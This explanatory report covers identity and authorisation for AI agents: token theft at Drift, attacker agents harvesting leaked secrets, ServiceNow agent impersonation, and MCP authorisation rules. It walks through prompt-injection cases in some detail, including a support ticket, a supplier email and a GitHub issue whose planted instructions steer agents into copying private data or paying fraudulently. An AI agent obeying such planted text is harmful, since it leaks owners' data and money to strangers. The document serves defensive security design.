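### Ninety days or ten minutes

A shorter lifetime limits how long a stolen token can be used. If a thief copies the invoice agent's access token at a random moment in its lifetime, a 90-day token has 45 days left on average, and a 10-minute token has five minutes.

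The company can shorten the first figure by revoking the token. If it takes 12 days to do so, as in the Drift case, the thief can use the 90-day token for an average of

12 − 12² / (2 × 90) = 11.2 days.

The subtraction accounts for tokens that would have expired before the company acted. The result is still about 3,200 times five minutes. The 10-minute token will usually have expired before anybody reads the alert, so the company's reaction time hardly matters.

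A stolen refresh token undoes this gain. The thief can exchange it for a new access token every ten minutes, so the exposure again lasts the full 12 days. Services often store the two kinds of token together, and the Drift attackers took both. Shorter-lived access tokens alone would therefore probably have changed little. The thief may also need the client's secret, but an intruder inside the client's servers has a good chance of finding that too.

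Rotation offers partial protection by having the authorisation server issue a new refresh token at each renewal and cancel the old one. If the thief and the real client both try to use the same refresh token, the second attempt fails, and the server can treat it as a sign of theft and cancel the whole series. At Drift, this could have raised an alarm at the next renewal after the theft, unless the intruder could keep taking the latest token from the store.

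### Brokers, bound tokens and token exchange

A credential broker is a service that stores long-lived secrets and either issues short-lived tokens or attaches the credential to outgoing requests. When a model submits a payment request, the broker checks it and adds the token without passing the token to the model. OpenAI recommends this kind of arrangement. It would have prevented most of the leaks that Apiiro found, because a model cannot write a password it never received into a command.

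It would have been less useful at Drift, where the attackers never went through the model. A separate broker could have detected a sudden rise in requests or blocked the bulk release of tokens. But a broker that holds credentials for hundreds of companies is an attractive target, and Drift's token store had much the same weakness. OpenAI also points out that shutting off a broker only stops it from issuing new tokens, so responders still have to deal with those already issued.

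Bound tokens address the theft more directly. These are the sender-constrained tokens that the IETF recommends, and there are two standard ways to tie them to a private cryptographic key that the client keeps:

- In mutual TLS, the client presents a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection and proves that it holds the matching private key. The token contains a fingerprint of the certificate, and the service compares the two.
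- In DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client signs a short statement for each request, which contains the web address, the time and a unique identifier. The token contains a fingerprint of the client's public key, so the service can check the signature. A copied statement is no use for a different address, and a service that remembers the identifiers can also refuse a repeat.

If Drift's tokens had been bound to a private key, the attackers could not have used them over Tor without that key. They could have copied the key too if Drift kept it in a file next to the tokens. If Drift kept it in a hardware module that signs requests but never releases the key, they would have had to send every request through Drift's own systems. They might still have stolen data this way, but Salesloft could have ended the theft by removing the attackers from its servers. The customers' services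 would also have had to support bound tokens, which Drift could not arrange alone.

Token exchange, defined in the standard RFC 8693, limits what a stolen token permits. A client sends the authorisation server a token it already has and asks for another, for example one with a narrower scope or for use at a single service. The new token can also name both the person who gave the authority and the program acting for her. In the design that OpenAI describes, the company first issues a token for the task, bound to the agent's runtime and to the person or system that started it. The harness exchanges this token for a short-lived credential for one resource and one action. The invoice agent could then get one token to read a purchase order and later another to create a payment. The rule that each service must reject tokens meant for another service becomes important with MCP, which a later section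 covers.

If Drift had used narrow tokens, a thief who copied its credentials during a chat might have obtained one visitor's contact details instead of 10,000 support cases. But narrow tokens are obtained by exchanging broader ones, so if Drift had stored the broad tokens along with its means of exchanging them, the attackers could have made as many narrow tokens as they liked. Token exchange helps most when the customer keeps the broad token, because the customer's server can then refuse requests that don't match a current task.

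Drift's customers could also have considered whether a sales chat agent needs to read support cases. Excluding those cases from the agent's access scope would have protected the secrets in them even if the attackers had stolen every token and key Drift held.

### An attacker's agent finds a leaked secret

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) described attackers who used agents to steal secrets. They used ARTEX, a framework for testing a system's security by attacking it, to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) explains that the operator sets a goal and the agents plan and carry out the steps. ARTEX's developer published it in July and closed the source in October, but by then there were more than 12,000 copies of the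 code.

An application secret is much like a password for a program. Anyone who has it can sign in as the application and get new access tokens until the company revokes the secret, so short token lifetimes don't keep an attacker out, just as with a stolen refresh token. In one case Microsoft documented, an agent found an application secret in a public repository and used it to sign in to the victim's Microsoft cloud account. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store keys and passwords.

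The agent also corrected its own error. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article sponsored by GitGuardian, its first requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong API version. About 28 seconds later, requests with the right version succeeded. An experienced attacker could have made the same correction, but would have needed to be at the keyboard.

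The five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average, as Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses. Reports also disagree about the software. GitGuardian's article connects the case to ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* states that Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general. Microsoft's own summary is compatible with either account, since it names ARTEX as the tool that searched GitHub and attributes the later steps to agents working for the attackers.

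GitGuardian tested the search step separately by giving a version of ARTEX a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. The agent found eight of them in every run in which it investigated, even when the prompt did not mention secrets. One was an AWS key that the developer had deleted in the next change but that remained in the Git history. The model refused to use the credentials, so the test shows only how easily an agent can find them. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

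A 10-minute token protects slightly less against an automated attacker, since five minutes can be long enough to take data. But the attacker has to find the token before it expires. A 10-minute token left in last year's code no longer works, whereas an application secret left there may still give access to the account. Deleting the secret from the code doesn't disable it, so the company has to revoke it.

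Microsoft recommends managed identities where services support them. With a managed identity, the cloud platform authenticates the application, so developers have no secret to put in their code. If the victim had used one, the agent would have found no credentials in the repository to sign in with. An intruder who took control of the running application could still act with its permissions, so the company would also need to limit which keys in the vault the application could read.

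## ServiceNow: agents run under another person's identity

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run internal services such as IT support. The software stores their support tickets and user accounts, and often financial or health records. ServiceNow's AI agents, sold as Now Assist, can read and change this data. By default, an agent has the rights of the person who starts it, according to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*. This is safe only if the platform correctly identifies that person and the agent does only what they asked. In late 2025, Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, showed how each of these conditions could fail.

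Most of the public detail comes from AppOmni, which has a commercial interest. It announced a product to protect ServiceNow's agents in the same month that one of the findings appeared (AppOmni, 2025). ServiceNow has confirmed the main facts of both findings, but there is little other independent evidence. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, found no published outside testing of ServiceNow's agents.

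### An email address as proof of identity

Before it had AI agents, ServiceNow had a chatbot called Virtual Agent, which follows fixed scripts for jobs such as resetting a password. Companies can connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that employees can use it without logging in to ServiceNow. AppOmni describes two checks on such a connection. The outside program authenticates itself with a secret, much like a password. A linking rule then matches the person typing to a ServiceNow account, and the chatbot acts with that account's rights.

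When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, both checks were weak. The secret was the same at every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact any company with these connections switched on. The linking rule required only an email address, with no second factor such as a code from a phone. An outsider who had the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as that administrator without going through the company's usual login page.

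With the old chatbot, this would have done limited harm. The attacker could have posed as a trusted colleague and asked IT support staff for a new account, but would not have seen their replies, which went to a preset address. AI agents made the weakness much more serious. Costello found that the same connection could start any active agent that the impersonated user had permission to run, even if the company had never made that agent available in a chat channel.

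One of the example agents ServiceNow shipped to customers could create records in any table, including those that list users and their roles. Costello had it create an account and give that account the administrator role. He put both steps in one instruction because the second needed the new account's identifier, which the agent could access but the attacker could not see. He then set a password through the ordinary reset page and logged in.

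The agent asked for approval before each change. An attacker could not see the request but could guess when it would come, so Costello waited eight to ten seconds and then sent a message telling the agent to proceed. The platform accepted this message as the administrator's consent. Such approval protects a company only if the approver has to prove their identity again through a channel the attacker doesn't already control.

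The system did not authenticate the user. ServiceNow wrote the flaw's public entry, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), which rates the severity 9.3 out of 10 and classifies the problem as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That classification fits the example agent, which had far more power than an example needs, but not the linking rule that let the attacker in.

AppOmni reported the finding on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow treated it as a flaw and a week later updated most of the systems it hosts, replacing the shared secret and removing the example agent. Customers who run the software on their own servers had to install the update themselves. The public entry for the flaw followed on 12 January 2026. According to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before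 the fix.

AppOmni calls these changes "point-in-time fixes" because a customer can still build an equally powerful agent or a connection with equally weak identity checks. It recommends that customers require a second factor whenever a connection links a person to an account. This would have stopped the attack at the first step, even if the attacker knew the secret. AppOmni also advises companies to review agents before they go live and to switch off unused ones, because the attack could reach any active agent.

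### A planted request in a support ticket

The other finding, which AppOmni published in November 2025, concerned how Now Assist agents pass work to each other and involved no impersonation. When an agent cannot finish a task alone, a component called the orchestrator looks for another agent that can. It considers only agents that are on the same team and are set to be discoverable. AppOmni found that ServiceNow automatically put agents in the same chat channel into one team and made them discoverable by default, often without the customer realising.

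Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One sorted support tickets into categories, and the other could read, create and update tickets and similar records. He also created an ordinary user who could open tickets but could not read anyone else's. As that user, he opened a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent that read it to copy in the text of a second ticket, which the user had no right to see. If the agent could not do this itself, it was to find another agent that could.

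When the administrator used the first agent on the ticket, that agent called the second agent, which copied the text. The ordinary user could then read the text in a ticket they owned. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out of the company.

Both agents ran with the administrator's rights and differed only in their tools. Only the user who wrote the ticket had low privileges. The platform allowed the copy because the administrator was entitled to read the second ticket. It did not check whether that user could read the second ticket, or whether copying text between tickets was relevant to categorising one.

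ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents had behaved as intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. The attack worked only when the tools ran without approval. For powerful tools, AppOmni recommends supervised mode, in which the user approves each action. It also advises customers to divide agents into teams by task, so that an agent that categorises tickets cannot call on one that edits them.

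Supervised mode would help more here than in the impersonation attack, because the approval request would go to the real administrator. She might still approve the copy without reading closely, especially if she handles dozens of requests a day. Customers can change these settings, as ServiceNow says, but when the platform groups agents automatically, the customer hasn't chosen to connect them. It would have been safer to keep agents apart until an administrator connected them.

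### Three models of authority

A company can give an agent its own rights, the rights of the person using it, or only the rights that both of them have. ServiceNow offers all three:

- **The agent's own rights.** The agent runs as what ServiceNow calls an "AI user", an account with a fixed set of roles. These may allow more than the person who starts the agent could do herself.
- **The user's rights.** The agent runs as a "dynamic user", which means that it takes on the roles of whoever started it.
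- **The intersection.** An administrator lists the roles that the agent may use, and the agent gets only those that are on the list and also belong to the user. ServiceNow calls this role masking.

Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that role masking became a required setting in the December 2025 release. His post does not connect the change to AppOmni's findings. Microsoft has long applied the same rule to programs that act for a signed-in person. Its *Develop delegated permissions strategy* gives the example of a program with permission to update every employee's profile. An employee who runs it still can't edit her colleagues' profiles, because she doesn't have permission to edit them herself.

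To see the differences, suppose two people use the invoice agent from the first section. A clerk maintains the supplier records, so she can read purchase orders and change suppliers' bank accounts. She cannot create payments, because the company doesn't want one clerk to be able to redirect a payment and then send it. The finance manager can do all three. The agent's own account can read purchase orders and create payments, but cannot change bank accounts.

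| Request made through the agent | Agent's own rights | User's rights | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk: read a purchase order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clerk: change a bank account | No | Yes | No |
| Clerk: create a payment | **Yes** | No | No |
| Manager: read a purchase order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager: change a bank account | No | Yes | No |
| Manager: create a payment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

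The bold cell shows the confused deputy problem. The clerk cannot create a payment, but the agent can, and it will create one for her if nobody checks who is asking. She could use her normal access to change a supplier's bank account to her own and then ask the agent to pay that supplier, so separating the two jobs would no longer protect the company.

Running the agent with the user's rights closes this gap, but gives the agent more rights than it needs when the manager uses it. An agent meant only to process invoices can then also change bank accounts. The excess is greater when the user is an administrator, as in both of Costello's demonstrations. Limiting the agent to the rights that it and the user both have removes the excess and still gives the clerk no rights she lacks. It also makes the agent less useful to the manager, because it can no longer update the bank accounts that she is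 allowed to change.

### When the user's own agent reads hostile text

The intersection rule compares the rights of the user and the agent but does not account for who wrote the text that the agent reads. If *U* is the set of actions the user may take and *A* is the set the agent may take, the agent can take any action in *U* ∩ *A*. For the manager and the invoice agent, the intersection contains reading purchase orders and creating payments.

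Suppose the manager asks the agent to process the morning's invoices, and a supplier's email contains hidden instructions to pay $4,900 to an unfamiliar account. The manager and the agent may both create payments, so the intersection of their permissions allows the call. The supplier has no access to the payments API, but the check doesn't include the supplier's permissions. The agent is again a confused deputy, this time acting for the person who wrote the email, and the "Yes" in the last row of the table applies to this fraudulent payment as well as to the legitimate ones.

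Role masking would have only partly stopped the ticket attack, for the same reason. An agent that edits tickets needs a role that lets it read and update them, and the administrator has that role too, so the copying would still have been possible unless the role itself distinguished between tickets. Masking could have stopped the more serious version, in which an agent made a user an administrator, because no ticket agent needs a role that can do that. The intersection limits the damage from a hijacked agent to what its job requires, which still allows a lot of damage for many jobs.

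One could also require the author's rights, *W*, and allow only *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *W*, which is the rule Willison and Bista discussed. The author of Costello's ticket could not read the second ticket, so under this rule the agent could not have copied it. But the rule would also stop the invoice agent from paying genuine invoices.

Checking the task can be less drastic. If the payments API compares each payment with the company's records, the hidden instruction fails even though the manager and the agent both have permission to pay. This is the task-scoped authority that OpenAI describes. The access table cannot represent it because the table covers only kinds of action.

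### Handing work to another agent

Companies often split a job between several agents, and permissions can grow at each hand-over. To prevent this, an agent should pass on only permissions it already has, and fewer where the next step needs fewer. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes how the platform does this when a workflow, a fixed series of steps, calls an agent that then calls a tool. At each stage, the platform first checks whether the caller may use the next component, then removes any roles not on that component's approved list.

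Suppose the manager has four roles, which cover purchase orders, payments, supplier records and personnel files. She starts an invoice workflow that calls the invoice agent, which uses a skill (ServiceNow's name for a reusable prompt) to summarise purchase orders.

| Stage | Approved roles | Roles that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | – | Orders, payments, suppliers, personnel |
| Workflow | Orders, payments, suppliers | Orders, payments, suppliers |
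| Invoice agent | Orders, payments | Orders, payments |
| Skill | Orders | Orders |

Adding roles to a list cannot give a component a role the manager lacks. If somebody adds the system administrator role to the skill's list by mistake, the skill still gets only the orders role, because the manager isn't a system administrator. Skills are the only tools that can have their own list. Other tools use whatever roles the agent still has.

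The chain breaks if an administrator sets a stage to run as an AI user. ServiceNow doesn't apply masking there, and the agent gets every role that its own account has. Suppose the workflow's list contained only the orders role, but the invoice agent ran as an AI user with roles for orders and payments. The agent would then regain the payments role that the workflow had given up. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, the same thing happens when the workflow itself runs as an AI user. Later stages then compare their lists with that account's roles instead of those of the person who started the work.

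Chen says that running an agent under another identity is useful when the agent needs greater or different permissions than the user has. For example, an employee who is not allowed to read her colleagues' calendars might ask an agent whether a meeting room is free. The agent can read the calendars and answer yes or no. This is reasonable as long as the agent can do little else and the platform strictly controls who may call it. But the design makes the agent a potential confused deputy.

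The agents in the ticket attack had no such limits between them. The recruited agent worked with all the administrator's rights, although it ran only because of a request to categorise a ticket. If the first agent had held only the roles needed for categorising, and passed on only those, the recruited agent could not have made anyone an administrator.

### What the audit log keeps

Rights are only part of what an agent should hand over. The next service also needs to know for whom the agent is working, and so does anyone who later investigates. Suppose the company finds a suspicious payment. Its log might contain any one of these entries:

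1. The invoice agent created payment 4471.
2. The finance manager created payment 4471.
3. The invoice agent, acting for the finance manager on task 212, created payment 4471.

The company cannot tell from the first entry who asked for the payment. If the agent runs with its own rights, the clerk could have asked for it. The agent may have handled hundreds of invoices for several people that day, and investigators would have to match times against other records to guess who started this one. The Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario has the same weakness, since every action is recorded under the trusted agent's name.

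The second entry records a person's name but not the agent's involvement. The manager may truthfully say that she never made the payment, but the log will list it as hers. The company also can't search for everything else the agent did that day, because its actions look the same as hers. If such a log were the only evidence of Costello's impersonation attack, it would look as if one administrator had simply created another.

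The third entry is an "on behalf of" record. GitLab, a software development platform, creates one by putting two identities in the same token. The token belongs to the agent's service account, and its scopes include the ID of the person who started the work. When an agent writes tests for a developer, GitLab records the code change as the service account's work on the developer's behalf. Tokens obtained through token exchange can also carry both identities between services.

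OpenAI recommends that the record connect the person or system that started the work to the agent, the task, the action and its result. It should also include any approval the agent received. In a chain of agents, each should add its name to the record and keep the earlier ones. Otherwise the last agent's entry would show only that another agent had called it, and investigators would have to reconstruct the rest.

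Even a complete chain can fail to identify the attacker. In the impersonation attack, it would have listed the administrator as the person who started the work, because the platform treated the attacker's requests as hers. In the ticket attack, it would have listed the right administrator, but not the user whose text redirected the agents. To find that user, investigators need to know which records the agents read before they acted. OpenAI suggests keeping references to these records instead of full copies, since the text may be private.

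### Separate accounts or the user's own

Security teams disagree about whether an agent should have its own account. OpenAI argues that it should, and that companies must not treat agent and employee identities as interchangeable. With a separate account, the company can monitor the agent, shut it off without locking out a person, and set rules that would make no sense for staff. Microsoft, which gives agents identities in its company directory, blocks some high-risk permissions for all agents, even though an administrator could grant them to other software.

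Some work, such as processing invoices overnight, also runs without a signed-in user whose rights the agent could use. If the agent used a manager's account, it would stop working when she left the company unless somebody kept her account open.

One reason to run an agent under the user's own account is that an agent with only her rights cannot do anything for her that she could not do herself (the bold cell in the access table). The company has usually reviewed those rights already, and if she moves to another department, her agents lose access when she does. If the agent has a separate account, the company has to maintain it, and the previous section showed how readily companies forget such accounts. The account's permissions also tend to grow, because an agent that serves twenty people needs permission to do whatever any of them might ask.

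Even when agents have separate accounts, one mistake can affect many of them. The identity security firm Semperis notes that Microsoft's agent identities inherit permissions from a parent, called a blueprint. If somebody gives the blueprint too much access, every agent created from it gets that access too. But Microsoft's design includes a field for sponsors, the people who answer for an agent, which makes it more likely that someone will notice the problem.

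Much of the disagreement disappears once identity and rights are decided separately. GitLab's token lets a log name both the agent and the person. With Microsoft's delegated access, a program can have its own identity and still be limited by what the user may do, since Microsoft explains that both need authorisation. For work that a person starts, recording both identities and limiting the agent to the user's rights seems clearly better than using either account alone, because the company gets a usable log and the clerk still can't create a payment.

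Unattended work is still harder to secure because the agent has to use its own access rights. The company can at least keep those rights few and restrict who and what can start the agent. If an invoice agent runs whenever an email arrives, any stranger can start it, so it should not have permission to pay a bank account that nobody has checked.

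## The Model Context Protocol: authorisation between agents and services

Every service has its own API, so developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of an agent application and a service. MCP, which Anthropic published in November 2024, replaces these connectors with one common format. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), its software kits now get more than 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads include automated builds and repeat installations, so the figure is a poor measure of how many companies use MCP.

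An MCP client is the part of the harness that sends requests. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, usually by translating each request into a call to a service's API. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a format for its arguments. The client fetches the list of tools, the harness puts their descriptions into the model's context, and the model chooses which tools to use. Some servers run on the user's computer, and the client reaches others over the web.

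### From a refused request to a token

Suppose the invoice agent reaches its payments provider through an MCP server that the provider runs. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 edition, defines the rules for this connection. They build on OAuth, with the MCP server as the resource server and the MCP client as the OAuth client.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with the status code 401 and gives the address of a document about itself. It should also name the scope that the request needs.
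2. The client reads the document to find out which authorisation server issues tokens for the payments server. It then fetches a description of that authorisation server, which contains the addresses for signing in and for obtaining tokens.
3. The client identifies itself. It can use an identity that the authorisation server already knows, or give the address of a web document in which its developer states its name and the addresses to which the authorisation server may send replies.
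4. The client opens the finance manager's browser at the authorisation server, with a request that names the payments server. She signs in and approves the access.
5. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code. The client exchanges the code for an access token and names the payments server again.
6. The client attaches the token to every request. The payments server checks that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for use at the payments server.

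In steps 4 and 5, the client names the payments server using a parameter defined in a separate standard, RFC 8707. The service a token is meant for is called its audience. Suppose the manager also connects the agent to a calendar server, and the same authorisation server issues tokens for both. The calendar server's operator can see the tokens the agent sends there and could try them on the payments server. The payments server rejects them because it checks each token's audience.

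The security considerations of the Model Context Protocol (2026) note that audience binding works only when the authorisation server supports it. Clients must send the parameter regardless, and MCP servers must verify that each token was meant for them. If the authorisation server ignores the parameter, its tokens may not name an audience, and a compliant MCP server must then refuse them. A developer may be tempted to remove the check to make the connection work.

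The flow is also weaker on least privilege than it appears. If the server doesn't name a scope in its refusal, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only what basic use requires, but the server's developer decides what goes on it. When a later request needs a wider scope, the server refuses it with a 403 code and the client asks for a new token. The protocol specifies that clients request the old scopes along with the new ones, so that the agent keeps the permissions it needs for other operations. Permissions therefore tend to accumulate. For example, an invoice agent that once corrected a supplier's address may still have permission to change addresses during every later payment.

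### What earlier editions lacked

The first edition had no authorisation flow. Atlas (2026), an online survey of the protocol, describes how later editions added one. In the March 2025 edition, the MCP server was also the OAuth server, so a developer who only wanted to offer a few tools also had to handle sign-in and issue tokens. Clients looked for these functions at fixed addresses. The June 2025 edition separated offering tools from handling sign-in and tokens, introduced the discovery documents and the named resource, and forbade servers from passing tokens on. The November edition made the web document in step 3 the preferred way for a client to identify itself.

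The July 2026 edition closed a gap that appears when a client deals with several authorisation servers. An attacker who runs one of them can mislead the client about which server sent a code, and the client may then send the attacker a code from a legitimate server. To prevent this, the client now records which authorisation server should reply, and checks that the reply names that server before using the code. The client must also keep its credentials for each authorisation server separate, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

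The protection isn't complete yet, because authorisation servers "should" include their name in the reply but don't have to. If a server leaves it out and has never announced support for it, the client proceeds without the comparison. The protocol's maintainers expect to require the name in a future edition. Descope, which sells sign-in software, describes the July requirements as formalising what mature authorisation servers already do. That seems fair, but the requirements matter most for less mature servers.

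### Passing a client's token to another service

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards whatever token the client sends to it on to another service. This is the simplest design when, for example, a company's own MCP server for invoices calls an outside payments API.

| Stage | Token passed through | Rule followed |
|---|---|---|
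| Token the client obtains | One for the payments API | One for the MCP server |
| Check at the MCP server | None | Rejects any token not meant for this server |
| Token the payments API receives | The client's, unchanged | A separate one that the MCP server obtained |
| Caller in the API's log | The client | The MCP server |

With the shortcut, the MCP server needs no credentials of its own, and the payments API applies the manager's permissions directly. But because the server accepts other services' tokens, a thief who has copied a payments token out of a log file can send it to the server and have the request reach the API from a trusted address. A client whose token also works at the API can bypass the server, along with any rate limit or payment check the company put there. If a payment goes wrong, the API's log may name the client even though the MCP server sent the request, and the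 MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart.

The rule therefore requires two tokens, each with its own audience. The MCP server can obtain its token through the token exchange described in the section on Drift. The new token can then also name the manager, which keeps the main advantage of the shortcut. However, a company can't tell from outside whether someone else's MCP server follows the rule. The payments API can't detect a violation either, because a token that the client obtained for the API passes the API's audience check no matter who delivers it.

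### One consent, two clients

The guidance's other warning is about MCP servers that act as proxies. Suppose a proxy connects many agents to an accounting service. The proxy uses a single client identity with the accounting service, whichever agent makes the request. The first time the manager uses the proxy, the accounting service asks for her consent and records it in a cookie in her browser. The proxy also lets new clients register automatically, which an attacker can use to exploit her earlier consent.

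| Step | Proxy doesn't ask for consent | Proxy asks for consent to each client |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives his own return address | The proxy accepts | The proxy accepts |
| 2. He sends the manager a link, and she opens it | The request goes straight to the accounting service | The proxy shows a page with the client's name, the access it wants and its return address |
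| 3. Consent | The accounting service finds the cookie and doesn't ask | The manager refuses |
| 4. Result | The proxy sends a code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token | The accounting service never receives the request |

With that token, the attacker can use the accounting service through the proxy as if he were the manager. The proxy is a confused deputy because it uses her consent for his client. The accounting service worked normally, since it had a record of her consent to the proxy and the request did come from the proxy. Only the proxy can detect that a different client is now using it, so it has to ask the manager for her consent to that client.

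The Model Context Protocol includes detailed rules for the consent page, and the order of events matters. The proxy marks the browser as approved so that it can recognise the reply from the accounting service. If the proxy does this before the manager clicks "approve", an attacker can craft a link that skips the page.

The consent page also has to give a busy user enough information to refuse a malicious client. The client's name is weak evidence, because an attacker can choose any name when registering. The return address is better evidence, provided the user reads it. The July 2026 edition of the specification deprecates automatic registration in favour of the web document, which at least ties a client to an address that somebody controls. Attackers can publish web documents too, so the proxy still has to ask the user for consent.

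### The GitHub leak

On 26 May 2025 the Swiss security firm Invariant Labs published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which describes an attack on agents that use GitHub's official MCP server. The server lets an agent read repositories and issues (bug reports or requests that users file with a project) and propose code changes. In the demonstration, a user of Anthropic's Claude Desktop had one public and one private repository. The attacker filed an issue in the public repository, which anyone with a GitHub account can do. In it, the attacker asked for more information about the project's author and directed whoever handled the issue to the author's other repositories.

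The user asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, followed its instructions to access the private repository, and put what it found there into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it.

| Call | Did the token allow it? | Did the user's task need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issues in the public repository | Yes | Yes |
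| Read the private repository | Yes | No |
| Open a pull request on the public repository | Yes | No |

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack used no bug in the server, which had access to the private repository because it worked through the user's account. The researchers also told DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* that the problem was one of architecture. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, recognised his lethal trifecta, since a single server gave the agent private data, text from strangers and a way to publish.

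None of the rules in this section would have stopped the leak. The token was genuine, it was meant for GitHub, and its scope covered all three calls. The protocol determines whether a client may make a given kind of request to a given server. It has no field for the agent's task, so the server can't check whether reading a private repository is relevant to sorting public issues.

If the token had covered only the public repository, the second call would have failed and the agent would have had nothing to leak. Narrowing the token is probably the best remedy for an agent that works on one project at a time. It helps less when a developer wants a single agent for public and private work, because that agent needs both permissions and only the combination is dangerous. The harness could restrict the combination, for example by preventing an agent that has read a stranger's issue from opening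 private repositories until it starts a new session.

The user could also have refused the second call when the agent asked for approval. But the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow".

### Trust in the server itself

In the GitHub case, the server was not malicious, and the hostile text came from an outsider. The people who write a server can insert hostile instructions more easily, because its tool descriptions go straight into the model's context, while users often see only the tools' names. For example, the description of a supposed currency conversion tool can include an instruction to fetch the supplier list and include it with every conversion.

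Reading a server's tool descriptions before approving it protects a user only until those descriptions change. MCP lets servers change their tools after connection, which is useful when a service adds a function. A client can ask the server to notify it of such changes, but the notification doesn't show whether a change is harmless. A safer client would store a fingerprint of each description when the user approves it, and request approval again if the description no longer matches.

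A fingerprint of a tool's description doesn't detect changes to its code. In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported this problem in postmark-mcp, a package on the public registry npm that let agents send email through the Postmark service. The package's publisher had no connection to Postmark. Early versions worked as described, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The agent had permission to send the emails, and they still reached their intended recipients. Users could have avoided the change by installing a fixed version and reviewing updates before accepting them.

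Servers that run on the user's computer pose risks beyond the misuse of their tools. The Model Context Protocol warns that a local server may have direct access to the user's system, and that an attacker can hide a harmful command in the settings that start it. Isolating the server from the user's files limits the damage from either.

A hostile remote server can also exploit discovery because, before anyone has signed in, the client fetches URLs that the server supplies. If the client runs in a company's cloud, the server can supply a URL that points inside the company's network, for example to the internal service that gives cloud programs their credentials. Error messages may then leak the response to the attacker. The guidance recommends that clients accept only HTTPS URLs, refuse private addresses and apply the same checks to redirects. It also suggests sending discovery requests through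 a proxy that blocks internal destinations, because attackers can disguise addresses in ways that custom checks often miss.

The July 2026 edition moved another duty to servers by removing sessions from the protocol. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished batch of payments, now gives the client an identifier, which the client sends back with the next request. The guidance forbids servers from treating this identifier as proof of identity, because anyone who guessed or stole it could then continue somebody else's batch. It recommends random identifiers, which the server should tie to the user named in the verified token.

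### How servers authenticate in practice

Most published servers don't seem to use the flow described above. IAMDevBox, a blog on identity management, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth.

The analysis counted published code, so an abandoned project had the same weight as a server that thousands of people use. It also left out closed-source servers, including many that large software companies run for their customers, and these may well use OAuth more often. The share of agent traffic that relies on static keys could therefore be much lower than 53%.

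Static keys can also comply with the protocol. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and under the protocol, local servers should take their credentials from the environment in which they run instead of following the OAuth flow. Developers with a local server usually do this by putting a key in a configuration file, the kind of file in which GitGuardian found valid secrets on public GitHub.

Some of the remaining 38.5% of servers may use other kinds of credential, and those that only convert units or look up public documentation may not need any. The concern is servers that hold a long-lived key to something valuable, and a percentage of all servers doesn't show how many of these there are.

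### The IETF draft on agent identity

MCP covers the connection between a client and a server, but not how an agent gets its own identity or what happens to that identity across a chain of services. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, addresses these questions without introducing a new protocol. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell identity products. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from the authors' side, argues that the field has "an assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards.

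The draft treats an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running program that needs an identity. The identity format comes from WIMSE, an IETF project on identifying workloads across systems, and SPIFFE, an existing scheme for the same purpose. OAuth handles delegated access. Another standard, the Shared Signals Framework, lets services notify each other when a session ends or an account looks compromised.

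The paper also adds a model of how these parts fit together, called the Agent Identity Management System, and some firm rules for agents. Each agent must have exactly one identifier and credentials that expire. The paper calls static API keys an "antipattern", which would rule out the method used by 53% of the servers in the analysis. The language model must have no access to credentials. Audit records must name the agent, the person or system it acts for, the action and the decision.

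Under the draft, a confirmation inside the agent's own interface does not count as authorisation. The authorisation server must obtain the approval itself, for instance through a notification on the user's phone. This rule would have blocked the faked approval in the ServiceNow impersonation attack. The draft acknowledges that the existing standard for such notifications fits poorly when an agent needs approval halfway through a task.

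They also recommend transaction tokens for requests that pass through several internal services. Such a token can be tied to one transaction and its details, including the amount, so an attacker who finds it in a log can't use it for a larger payment.

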